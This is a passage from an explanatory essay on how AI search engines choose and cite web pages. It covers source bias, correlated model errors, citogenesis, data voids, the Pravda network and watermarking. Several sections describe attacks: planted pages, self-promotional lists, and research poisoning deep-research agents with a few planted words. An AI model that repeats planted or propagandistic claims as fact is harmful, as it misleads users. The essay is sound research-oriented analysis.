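Huang and colleagues tested this explanation by changing which passages a retriever learns to rank lower. In one version, these were all passages that people had marked as relevant to other queries, so both sides of each comparison were equally polished. The average score was −0.023. When the passages came from the rest of the collection and closely resembled the right answer, it was −0.109. The explanation predicts this difference, but the first retriever was also worse at search, and changing the passages altered the task's difficulty as well as the passages' style.

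They also found that rewriting a passage with a language model shifts its vector in much the same direction each time. Subtracting the part of every vector that lies along this direction reduced the bias of one retriever, ANCE, to about a tenth of its original level on five collections, and the bias of four other retrievers to between 48% and 67%. A search company could apply this correction without retraining its models.

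No single surface feature accounts for the source bias. Across 57.6 million query-passage pairs, the correlation between perplexity and score was no stronger than −0.033, so perplexity explained at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores. Relevance labels are the best-supported cause so far, but researchers don't yet know exactly what retrievers learn from them.

### Queries written by models

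Many search systems still select their first candidates by matching words, which tends to favour human text. In *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025), the same team tested four word-matching formulas, including BM25, on eight collections of original passages and Llama 3 rewrites. With human-written queries, all four favoured the human passages on every collection.

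When GPT-4 reworded the queries, BM25's bias towards human text weakened on all eight collections, and on three it became a slight bias towards machine text. The researchers proved that, for one of the formulas, the expected score is highest for documents whose words have the same distribution as the queries' words. People and models choose words differently, so the formula favours documents written by the same kind of author as the query.

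This matters for generative search engines because they often write their own queries. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, reports that Google can split a search into several related sub-queries and cite the pages that appear most often across their results. That would explain how an AI Overview can cite pages outside the top 100 for the original search. It might also explain why more of those pages are machine written. Few people write a page on a very narrow question, but a content farm can cheaply produce pages on a great many of them. The scattered, little-known sites in the audit of four engines fit this explanation, but nobody has tested it directly.

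Limited access to reputable sources may be another reason. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research showing that reputable news sites are more likely than misinformation sites to block AI companies' crawlers. An engine that cannot read a newspaper's article may instead cite a page that summarises it.

Finally, the model that writes the answer may itself favour machine-written text. In *AIs Favoring AIs*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models choose between two products or two academic papers, one described by a person and the other by a model. The models tended to choose the one described by a model. Choosing a product is a different task from choosing a citation, but the result is consistent with what Kakimov and colleagues found at equal search rank.

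### A simulated web

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) of the South Korean search company NAVER simulated what happens to citations as machine-written pages accumulate. They took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO and collected ten pages for each from Google. They then had GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, write 20 new articles per question. For each article, they gave the model a random selection of the ten pages and told it to act as a search optimisation specialist and include distinctive keywords from those pages.

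The researchers added these articles to the pool one at a time until they made up two-thirds of it. At each step, a ranker (either BM25 or GPT-5-nano) chose ten documents, and GPT-5-nano wrote an answer from them with citations. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each answer agreed with the known one.

| Machine-written share of the pool | BM25: share of top ten | BM25: share of citations | BM25: correct answers | GPT-5-nano: share of top ten | GPT-5-nano: share of citations | GPT-5-nano: correct answers |
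|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 43% | 56% | 69.5% | 45% | 53% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68% | 77% | 69.1% | 76% | 79% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81% | 87% | 67.7% | 80% | 82% | 70.2% |

Machine-written articles were overrepresented in the top ten and, in every case, even more so among the citations. A system with no preference would have matched the first column throughout. The answers got no worse, so a company that monitored only accuracy would not have noticed the human sources disappearing from its citations.

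Accuracy held up because the new articles were correct more often than the original pages (67% compared with 52%, as judged by GPT-5-mini), since each article combined several pages that Google had ranked highly. But all 20 articles on a question drew on the same ten pages. An answer that cited eight of the articles would appear to have eight sources, even though all their information came from those ten pages and the model that wrote the articles.

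These conditions favoured the machine-written articles more than the real web does. GPT-5-nano wrote each article for the exact question the system would later be asked, with access to the competing pages. The experiment also had no comparison group of human writers with the same instructions, so it can't separate the effect of machine authorship from that of search optimisation. Commercial search uses much more than the words on the page, and Graphite found that machine-written articles rank lower in Google's actual results.

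In a second condition, the added articles were misleading. GPT-5-nano drafted them as clickbait without seeing the original pages, then replaced names and figures with plausible but wrong ones. When these articles made up two-thirds of the pool, they took 19% of the top ten places when BM25 ranked the results and less than 0.1% when GPT-5-nano did. They made up at most 0.5% of the answering model's citations. The proportion of correct answers fell from 68.2% to 65.6% with BM25 and from 68.4% to 67.9% with GPT-5-nano.

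Yu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5-nano detected and suppressed the bad articles. That may be true, but BM25, which only compares words and cannot recognise a false statement, also ranked the misleading articles far lower than the optimised ones. Much of the difference must therefore come from how the articles were written. The optimised ones drew on Google's top pages and repeated their keywords, while the misleading ones did neither. The experiment did not include the most worrying kind of article, which is as well optimised as the good ones but contains a deliberate error.

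## Is a machine-written page weaker evidence?

A machine-written page can be first-hand evidence or hardly any evidence, depending on where its information came from. Suppose an AI answer about beekeeping cites three pages, all written by language models, and a good detector flags all three.

A beekeeper reports on her web page that she lost 14 of her 40 hives over the winter. She counted the hives, typed some notes and had a model turn them into an article. No model could have supplied that count from its training, so it is nearly as good evidence as if she had written every word herself. But the model may have changed a number or added an explanation of why hives die that she never checked. If the AI answer gives the same count, it almost certainly took it from her page, so the reader still has only one source, the beekeeper.

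A cited page may be a model's summary of a government survey of hive losses. If the AI answer also drew on the survey and gives the same figure as the summary, that is decent evidence that the survey contains the figure, but not that the figure is right. A reader who can open the survey can look for the figure there and doesn't need the summary.

The last page is a model's account of hive losses, written from memory, and nobody checked it before publication. It is still some evidence, because models get most well-known facts right. But the reader already has the claim from one model, and getting it from a second adds little support if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

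Many pages mix these cases, and detectors can't separate them. Nobody seems to have measured how common each case is among the pages that AI systems cite.

### How much a second source adds

Agreement between two sources is stronger evidence if each is reliable and if neither tends to repeat the other's errors. To separate the two effects, suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true before the reader looks anything up, and a source asserts it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. If one source asserts the claim, its probability rises to 80%, because 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8.

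Two independent sources both assert the claim with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if it is true and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if it is false. If both assert it, the probability that it is true is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%.

Now suppose that the second source copies the first with probability c, and otherwise reaches its own conclusion. Then

P(both assert the claim, if true) = 0.8 × [c + (1 − c) × 0.8]

P(both assert the claim, if false) = 0.2 × [c + (1 − c) × 0.2]

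| Chance of copying (c) | Both assert it, if true | Both assert it, if false | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64% | 4% | 94% |
| 25% | 68% | 8% | 89% |
| 50% | 72% | 12% | 86% |
| 75% | 76% | 16% | 83% |
| 100% | 80% | 20% | 80% |

A second source that always copies the first leaves the reader 80% confident in the claim, the same as one source alone. Four such copies would still leave the reader at 80%, while five independent sources would raise that to 99.9%. A reader who doesn't know about the copying finds five pages that agree in both cases.

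The same arithmetic applies when a page agrees with a model's memory. For the beekeeper's count, c is close to 0. If the answering model wrote the page from memory, c is close to 1, and the reader learns little except that the model is consistent. If a different model wrote it, c depends on how often the two models make the same mistake.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how several hundred models answered multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice would give 33%. In a set of 349 models, whose questions mostly had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed on errors more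 often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Some of this agreement probably comes from the test. People also choose well-designed wrong options, and a few questions may have the wrong answer marked as correct. Accurate models mainly miss questions like these, which could make their errors look more alike. Still, the agreement can be extreme. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions, and on some of these they all chose the same wrong answer.

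Statements that are simply true or false are closer to the claims on a web page. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge the same statements. The rate at which two models both accept a false statement is

shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false statements that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The correlation between the models' written verdicts averaged 0.25. For two models that each accept 20% of false statements, the formula gives 8% shared errors, the same as in the table's row for copying a quarter of the time. If the correlation is the same for true statements, agreement from another model raises the probability from 80% to about 89%. That is less than the 94% from an independent source, but it is far from worthless.

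The figure could be worse for the models that write and answer today, since Kim and colleagues found stronger correlations among more accurate models. Suppose two better models each accept only 5% of false statements, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Both would accept the same false statement only 2.6% of the time, so their agreement would be more trustworthy overall. But each would repeat more than half of the other's errors, compared with 40% before. Checking one model against the other would therefore catch a smaller fraction of the remaining mistakes.

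Choosing a model from a different family does little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues also tested classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26, against 0.36 for pairs from the same family, but they still shared errors on 8.9% of false statements, against 9.8%. With another type, pairs from different families shared slightly more errors. How often each model was wrong mattered more than which company had built it. Adding more models also has limited value. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding by Kohli that nine leading models used as judges provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

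These experiments tested models on prepared questions and statements. Nobody has yet compared the errors on machine-written web pages with the errors in the answers that cite them. That comparison would be the most direct evidence.

### Do machine-written pages contain more errors?

If machine-written pages were also less accurate, each would be weaker evidence regardless of what it had in common with the answer. Dolezal and colleagues checked whether they were less accurate, using the same sample from which they estimated that about 35% of new websites were machine written or machine assisted by mid-2025. The sample was English pages that the Internet Archive had first saved in each of 33 months from August 2022 to May 2025. Pangram's commercial detector classified the pages.

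Three-quarters of the Americans the researchers surveyed believed that machine-written text was making factual errors more common. The researchers found no significant link between a month's share of machine-written text and its rate of factual errors. The correlation was −0.19 (p = 0.27), so errors were, if anything, slightly rarer in months with more machine-written text.

To count errors, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini pick up to five verifiable claims from each page, such as dates and statistics. Fifty people, recruited online, then searched for evidence and marked each claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence, or subject to conflicting evidence. The researchers counted only refuted claims as errors.

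The sample was very small for this purpose. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* reports that each annotator checked claims from five pages, which makes about 250 pages. Over 33 months, that is fewer than eight pages and at most 38 claims a month. If 5% of the claims on human pages were false and 10% of those on machine-written pages, the expected correlation with monthly samples of this size would be only about 0.14, because random variation would obscure the trend. A correlation over 33 months has to reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant, so the test would probably have missed even a doubling of the error rate.

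It would also miss claims that nobody can check. A model might invent an anecdote about an unnamed patient, or attribute advice to "many experts", and an annotator could find no evidence for or against it. Such claims did not count as errors, and GPT-4o-mini may have excluded many of them before the annotators saw the page. Dolezal told 404 Media that AI could be "quietly increasing the volume of unverifiable claims", as quoted by The Decoder. For someone checking a citation, such a claim may be worse than an error, because a search won't expose it.

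The researchers also found no significant correlation between machine-written text and the number of outbound links per 1,000 words (ρ = −0.12, p = 0.48). Machine-written pages seem to have about as many links as other pages, though the count included every link in the body of a page, including links to shops as well as sources.

They did find that machine-written pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than human pages were. On a scale where 1 means that two pages' vectors point the same way, the average similarity was 0.070 for machine-written pages and 0.053 for human ones. Both figures are close to zero because most pairs of pages are about different things. The gap could mean that models give similar accounts of the same subject, which would be a sign of dependence, or that people use models to write about a narrower range of subjects. Comparing pages on the same subject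 would help settle this.

### How an error returns as a source

Copying does the most damage when copies of a claim are treated as evidence for it. Wikipedia had this problem long before language models, and people call it citogenesis, after an xkcd comic. In *The Invention Of The Brazilian Aardvark*, Walsh (2014) retells the story of Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old who edited the article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, in July 2008 to say that it was also called a Brazilian aardvark, a name he had made up. About a year later, a search for the phrase returned hundreds of websites, and British newspapers later used it.

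In another case, a Wikipedia editor gave the wrong release year for a Casio watch in 2009, 1991 instead of 1989. The BBC repeated the error in 2011, and other editors then had trouble removing it because a normally reliable source supported it. They restored the correct year only after another news outlet examined the mistake in 2019.

Invented references spread through academic papers in much the same way. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay describes a nonexistent paper that has 43 citations in Google Scholar. Google Scholar creates records for some works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, so an invented paper can get an entry and a citation count. Tay, a librarian, asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper. ChatGPT said the paper existed and pointed to a web page, but that page only cited the paper.

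Some of the papers that cite this reference are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT. Tay isn't sure the dates are right, because the journals are low-quality, but suspects that people made at least some of the errors by copying reference lists they hadn't checked.

Language models have greatly increased the number of invented references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, tried to match 111 million references in 2.5 million papers to real works. Some genuine references always fail to match, so they used the failure rate from before language models as a baseline and counted only the excess. They estimated that papers in four repositories would gain about 147,000 invented references in 2025. They also compared biology preprints containing unmatched references with the versions later published in journals, and found that 85% of the invented references remained.

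The method probably misses the invented references that have spread furthest. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar consistently showed several papers citing a work with that title, so the paper with 43 citations might well have passed. They still found a growing number of references that match no real publication but already appear in other papers' reference lists. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) found nonexistent references in up to 6% of the papers at some conferences and warns that authors may now be copying them from Google Scholar.

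### When answers become pages

An AI answer can become a source for later AI answers if someone publishes it and a search engine finds it. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) simulates this loop. Druck and Smith both work for Graphite, a marketing firm that sells advice on visibility in AI search (Axios, *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content*).

The simulations began with real pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for a question. In each round, a model answered the question ten times from the available pages, then expanded one of its answers into an online article. In one version, the article replaced an original page. In the most realistic version, it joined a growing pool, and a search tool chose the ten most relevant passages for the next round. In a third version, ten articles replaced all the pages at once.

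Druck and Smith counted a question as collapsed when all ten answers listed exactly the same items or, if the question didn't call for a list, when the answers in every pair they compared were paraphrases of each other. Of 1,528 simulations with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, 1,216 (79.6%) ended in collapse. When Druck and Smith added no new articles, the answers kept their usual variety.

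One question was about the best streamers on Twitch, a live video site. GPT-5.2 first gave ten different answers. By the fifth round, all ten answers listed the same people. Ninja, who had often appeared in the early answers, was no longer listed, and xQc had gone from half of the answers to all of them. Nine runs of the same question ended with different lists. A reader who checked any of those lists would have found pages to support it, even though the names on it were largely due to chance.

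Machine authorship alone did not explain the collapse. According to a detector, about 40% of the original pages for the list questions were already machine written or mixed, but only 3% of those questions had collapsed at the start. When the model's own articles competed with the originals, it cited 38.9% of its own, 9.4% of the other machine-written pages and 7.4% of the human-written ones. Its own articles were also more direct and better organised. But after adjusting for eight quality ratings, Druck and Smith found that the model was still 26 percentage points more likely to cite an article if it had written it, while other machine-written pages were as likely to be cited as human-written ones. They could not tell whether the style of the model's articles or the opinions in them caused the difference.

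These conditions were harsher than those on the real web. Nobody published new human-written pages during the simulation, and each article answered the exact question the model would be asked again. Druck and Smith also left out factual questions, because answers to those ought to agree. Their results therefore concern loss of variety in matters of judgement, and a false date or dosage might not spread in the same way.

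### Accountability and the cost of copying

One could object that accountability for a page matters, not who or what wrote it. Content farms paid people to reword other sites' articles before models could do it, and a teenager made up the name "Brazilian aardvark" without a model. A model's draft that a hospital publishes after a doctor has checked it deserves more trust than a freelancer's rewrite of the top search results. Dolezal and colleagues add that language models can help people write in a second language. It would be unreasonable to discount a nurse's observations because a model had corrected her grammar.

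This is a good argument about reliability. A publisher with a reputation to lose has a reason to check what it publishes, and a proper check adds information the model didn't have. But accountability doesn't make sources independent. Newspapers that print the same agency report, for example, all rely on one source.

Druck and Smith concede that people who research an article from the same Google results also produce similar pages. But they argue that AI makes such pages far cheaper, and so makes it easier to flood the web with them. Their simulations often cost $5 or more each and took hundreds of calls to a model, so an article probably cost a few cents.

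Before language models, anyone could already paste a page into a new site, but a search engine can filter out word-for-word copies, and a reader may notice them. Rewording hides the common origin, as in the articles that Yu and colleagues generated, and it used to take a person's time.

When copies cost less to make, an unfamiliar page is more likely to be one, though each copy is worth as much as evidence as before. If that chance rose from 25% to 75%, two agreeing pages would make the claim in the earlier calculation 83% likely instead of 89%. Original work may also become scarcer. *AI and the Collapse of the www* presents an economic model in which AI answers divert the visits that pay for original content. Publishers can then produce too little to replace what goes out of date, even if every answer is accurate. This result is theoretical, but Agarwal and Sen measured a fall in clicks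 of the kind the model assumes.

The argument that machine-written pages are weaker evidence because they take little effort to produce is therefore strongest for anonymous pages. If the beekeeper gives her name and explains how she counted her hives, her count is good evidence even if many other pages copy one another. If a reader can't find out who published a page or where its information came from, she should assume that its agreement with the answer adds very little evidence.

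## Can someone publish a page so that AI systems will cite it?

Yes, and on an obscure subject one blog post can be enough. In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, spent about 20 minutes writing a page for his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". It ranked him first, based on a South Dakota championship that never took place. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact, he recalls in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Is Eating Itself & The SEO Industry Is The Source*.

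A citation to Germain's page passes almost every check. The page exists and supports the claim word for word. The citation is presumably faithful too, since the model could hardly have found the claim anywhere else. The page is also independent of the model because a person made the story up, so a perfect AI-text detector would have cleared it. Comparing an answer with its source can show that a model misread the page or invented something, but it can't expose a planted page, whose author wrote it to produce that answer. The reader has to check whether the page is reliable, for instance by looking for any other report of the championship.

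Germain also published a made-up ranking of traffic police by their skill with hula hoops. When his interviewer searched for it during the recording, Google's AI Overview named a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, who supposedly directed traffic with hoops. By then, Google and OpenAI had told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it.

### Data voids

Both of Germain's subjects were data voids, topics that good sources cover poorly or not at all. Researchers first used the term for search engines, which return whatever pages exist on such a topic. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) applies it to chatbots that search the web. A page claiming that Plato was a Spartan general would compete with thousands of better ones for the few places in the model's prompt, but a page about hot dogs and journalists had no competition. Gizmodo's *You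 Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that Google's search data for the topic is a flat line.

A void can fill up quickly. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take Germain's title by writing an article that said she had won a later contest, but the AI answer still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks his claim had an advantage because several blog posts and his own BBC article had repeated it by then, though this is a guess from one failed attempt. The BBC article said the claim was false, so if he is right, a correction helped to keep the error in place.

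News can also create a void, because reliable sources can take a few hours or days to cover it. In September 2025, the search consultant Lily Ray asked Perplexity for the latest news in her field, and its answer described a Google update that did not exist. Search Engine Journal reports that both pages it cited were machine-written posts on marketing agencies' blogs. Nobody seems to have planned this. The agencies were filling their blogs, and there was no better source for Perplexity to cite.

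### Lists that rank their own publisher first

Companies use the same method to sell things. A firm that makes payroll software publishes a list of the best payroll software and ranks its own product above some competitors.

Self-promotional lists are common among cited pages, but the most quoted figure overstates their share. Allsopp (2025), in *Do Self-Promotional "Best" Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?*, analysed 26,283 pages that ChatGPT had used as sources and found that "best" lists were the most prominent type, at nearly 44% of the pages according to Search Engine Journal. Germain told Scientific American that in about 44% of cases ChatGPT cites a company's list that ranks itself first, but the figure covers lists of every kind, including those by independent reviewers. Peec AI's *Self-promotional listicles analysis* counted self-promotional lists separately in 232,000 citations from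 the software-review field. They accounted for about 11% of citations overall, 10% to 11% for Google's AI Mode and Perplexity, and 4% for ChatGPT. Ahrefs, where Allsopp works, and Peec AI both sell tools for tracking a brand's visibility in AI answers.

An AI system may cite a company's page without recommending the company. SEO-DAY's *Self-promo listicles* describes a study in which Ray followed 100 searches for the best software of some kind between April and June 2026. Google's AI Overviews cited self-promoting lists 323 times, but in 224 cases (69%) they did not recommend the company that had published the list, which had therefore supplied evidence for its competitors. In the other 99 cases, the list may have led to the recommendation, or Google may have drawn on praise from other sites.

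The tactic may also be becoming less effective in ChatGPT. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, tracked more than 2 million citations and found that ChatGPT cited lists 30% less often in January 2026 than in December 2025.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

Propaganda is the more worrying use of planted pages, and researchers disagree about how well it works. The Pravda network is about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. It published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites drew fewer than a thousand visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, therefore suggested that the articles were meant for language models, a tactic it called LLM grooming.

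NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network. For each claim, NewsGuard wrote one neutral question, one that assumed the claim was true, and one request designed to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claims in a third of their answers. Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots a month later and found a far lower rate.

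| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 15 claims, each in three styles | 13 yes-or-no questions, asked repeatedly |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated the false claim | 33.6% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to a Pravda site | 12.4% | 8.2% |

The two audits found that chatbots cite the network at similar rates but repeat its claims at different rates, and the prompts probably explain much of that difference. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which invites the chatbot to explain a ban that never happened, while Alyukov and colleagues asked, "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" NewsGuard also scored an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat. In another audit, reported by the Russian investigative outlet The Insider, wording affected citations too. Chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources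 in 11% of answers to neutral questions and 24% of answers to openly manipulative ones.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to data voids. Three of their questions were about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers cited Pravda. Five questions came from NewsGuard's audit, and 14 of the 160 answers to them cited Pravda. The last five were about details found only in Pravda's stories, such as 13 supposed Pentagon laboratories in Armenia, and 20 of 160 answers cited it. Only four of the 34 answers that cited Pravda used it to support a false claim, but about ten others presented it as one of several conflicting reports.

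The products also differed widely around that low average. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the network and Grok cited it six times, which leaves 28 citations in Copilot's 104 answers, or 27%.

NewsGuard's audit is good evidence that a user who presumes a falsehood, or wants one, can often get a chatbot to repeat it. It is a poor guide to how chatbots answer neutral questions. The 5% figure is better evidence for that, though it rests on only 13 questions. The data-void explanation fits the pattern of citations well, but it doesn't show that flooding the web fails, because a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids whether or not it aims at them. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on neglected topics, while Pravda copies indiscriminately. That argument is about the network's intentions, which make no difference to a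 reader who lands on the cited page.

Pravda pages also reach readers through more respectable sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found them cited in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes, the user-written corrections on X.

A 2026 audit by the British think tank Demos examined how AI models handle claims from a different Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which poses as a human rights organisation and is under EU and US sanctions. Demos took 50 claims from ten of its articles, including one that Ukraine puts soldiers' corpses in meat products, and used them to write prompts in English, French and German for models from five companies. Miller, in *AI Manipulation*, puts the total at 3,000 answers. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6% endorsed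 the foundation's material, repeated it uncritically or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without disclosing that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claim.

OpenAI replied that Demos had tested a retired model that was never part of the public ChatGPT. The objection is fair, since GPT-4.1 Mini and Mistral Small 3.2 were small models and the audit may understate what the companies' best products can do. But the claims were so lurid that mainstream outlets had little reason to cover them, and a model's ability to assess sources matters most when such coverage is missing.

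### Optimising pages and poisoning collections

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the practice of writing or changing pages so that AI systems will retrieve, cite or recommend them. Miller counts more than 50 companies selling it. Early research found that an authoritative tone, quotations and statistics could affect whether a page appeared in an answer, but the researchers mostly gave the engine a fixed set of pages, and getting into that set is harder. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) cites a recent benchmark in which most GEO methods had no effect or did harm, while ordinary search engine optimisation still worked. Much of what these companies sell may therefore be worthless, but that offers little protection on topics where a page has no competition.

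*PoisonedRAG* (Zou et al., 2024) showed that an attacker could control a model's answers to chosen questions by adding a few crafted passages to the collection of documents it retrieves from. This requires the ability to add documents to the collection, which is hard to get for a company's private files, but anyone can add a comment to a public forum.

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested this with three open-source research agents and 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and investments. They altered the search results before the agents received them, so nothing false appeared on the real web. In one test, they added a sentence praising Sol Azteca, a restaurant that does not exist, to the results for a Reddit thread about food in Austin. The agent's report called the restaurant "highly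 recommended" and cited the thread.

With about 13 planted words on one page per topic, the invented name appeared in 22% to 37% of all reports, depending on the agent. Among reports whose searches returned the altered page, the share was 38% to 51%. (The paper's abstract gives the higher range as a share of all reports.) When the agents read whole threads, the planted text was at most 4% of what they retrieved, yet the name appeared in 30% to 53% of the reports exposed to it. The share varied widely by subject, with an invented roadside assistance company appearing in 45% to 100% of exposed reports and an invented cryptocurrency in 0% to 30%.

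This attack works even without a data void, on popular topics where the same few discussion threads turn up however the agent words its searches. On narrow questions about dietary supplements, the agents seldom retrieved the same thread twice, so they almost never saw the planted text. In a wider test with 460 supplement questions, an agent still recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports. Zhang and colleagues could not test the commercial agents without planting falsehoods on the live web, but 12% of the citations in Gemini's research reports went to pages that users can write on.

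### Spam rules and filters

In May 2026, Gizmodo's *Google's Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI* reported that Google had extended its spam rules to attempts to influence its AI answers. Google may lower a site that breaks the rules in its results or remove it. A separate rule forbids publishing many pages of low-value content to rank higher, "no matter how it's created", so it applies whether a person or a machine wrote the content. Another rule covers buying an expired domain for its reputation, as seems to have happened with CGS.org.

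There is little evidence yet that the new rule works. PPC Land dates public complaints about self-promoting lists in AI Overviews to May 2025, a year before Google changed the wording. Google began enforcing the rule with an update in June, but *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Search Engine Journal, 2026) reports that it had not explained how it would identify violations. *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that in late October Mueller, who works at Google, was still advising against such lists because the company's systems would eventually catch up. Peec AI found no sign that AI search engines systematically filter out these lists.

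Planted comments are even harder for automatic filters to detect. Zhang and colleagues tried three detectors based on perplexity, including Binoculars, and none had an AUROC above 0.68. The planted text was more predictable than ordinary comments, so a filter that removed unusual wording would have kept it and discarded real people's posts. They also compared each poisoned report with a clean report on the same question and found them very similar. They judged similarity against pairs of clean reports on different questions, which is too easy a baseline to beat, but a single added recommendation would be hard to notice with any such method.

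*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) proposes that, before choosing citations, the answering model classify each search result as usable evidence, a fallback or something to ignore. The model relies on the text of the results and a library of past experience, so it would have little to help it detect a plausible lie on an unfamiliar site.

### Reputation and independent sources

An engine can also favour sites with a good reputation. AI search engines already seem to do this to some extent, since *What Drives AI Citations?* reports that they strongly favour independent media over companies' own pages. This should help against self-promoting lists, but it helps much less on sites where anyone can write, because a planted comment on Reddit or a false edit to Wikipedia benefits from the site's reputation. In a data void, there may be no reputable page to favour.

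Zhang and colleagues barred one agent from eight sites with user-written content, including Reddit, which blocks any comments planted there. The average number of pages retrieved fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and the quality score given by an automated judge fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues count this as a loss of quality and argue that the score doesn't capture the value of first-hand experience. They may be right, but for questions about medicine or money, a drop of 0.04 is worth accepting to keep planted comments out.

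A stricter rule would require several independent sources before an engine stated a claim as fact. Ray's results suggest that Google already does something similar for recommendations, since a company's praise for itself was usually not enough. But independence is hard to establish. The Pravda network could supply 150 domains for one claim, but they would all be a single source. Planting text on three pages instead of one raised the success rate among exposed reports only from 38–51% to 42–62%, but three pages would satisfy a rule that only counted pages. An engine would need to trace each page's information to its origin, which is slow even for one claim.

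None of these studies tested such a rule. It would have stopped the hot dog story on the first day, when Germain's page was the only source. It would also have excluded the beekeeper's count of her own hives, unless the engine attributed the count to her and noted that nobody else had confirmed it.

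## Can watermarks show that a cited text came from a model?

An engine that counted independent sources would need to detect when several pages came from the same language model, and a watermark could show this. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer adds to generated text so that a matching detector can find it. The AI-text detectors described earlier classify a page by its style, so they may get worse as models learn to write more like people. A watermark detector avoids this weakness because it looks for a pattern that depends on a secret key, but it can only recognise text from models whose developers add watermarks.

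### Green lists

Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced the scheme that researchers still use as a point of comparison. Before the model chooses each token, the software takes these steps:

1. It combines the secret key with the token or tokens just before the gap, and uses the result to seed a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the model's vocabulary at random into a green list, which holds a share γ of the tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
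3. The software adds a fixed amount δ to the model's score for every green token. This multiplies the odds of a green token by e^δ.
4. The model picks its next token as usual, and the process starts again with a new split.

Anyone with the key can recreate each split and count how many of a text's tokens were on the green list. Text by a person, or by a model without the watermark, should contain about γT green tokens out of T. The test statistic is the number of standard deviations by which the actual count, G, exceeds that:

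z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

For an unmarked passage of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25, the expected number of green tokens is 50, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If the detector counts 90 green tokens, z is about 6.5. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when z is above 4, which should happen for about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) states that the formula is an approximation and produces more false positives than that, so some newer detectors compute the probability exactly.

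If an editor replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, each replacement removes the evidence at its own position and at every later position whose split depended on the old token. If each split depends on the four preceding tokens, a position keeps its evidence only when its own token and those four all survive, which has a probability of 0.75⁵, or 24%. The excess of green tokens then falls from 40 to about 10. With 60 green tokens, z is about 1.6, and roughly one human-written passage in 20 would score as high. If each split depended only on the one preceding token, z would be about 3.7, still just below the threshold.

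A watermark is easier to detect in a longer text, because z grows with the square root of T. A text in which 30% of tokens are green, like the edited passage, would reach a z of 4 at about 1,200 tokens.

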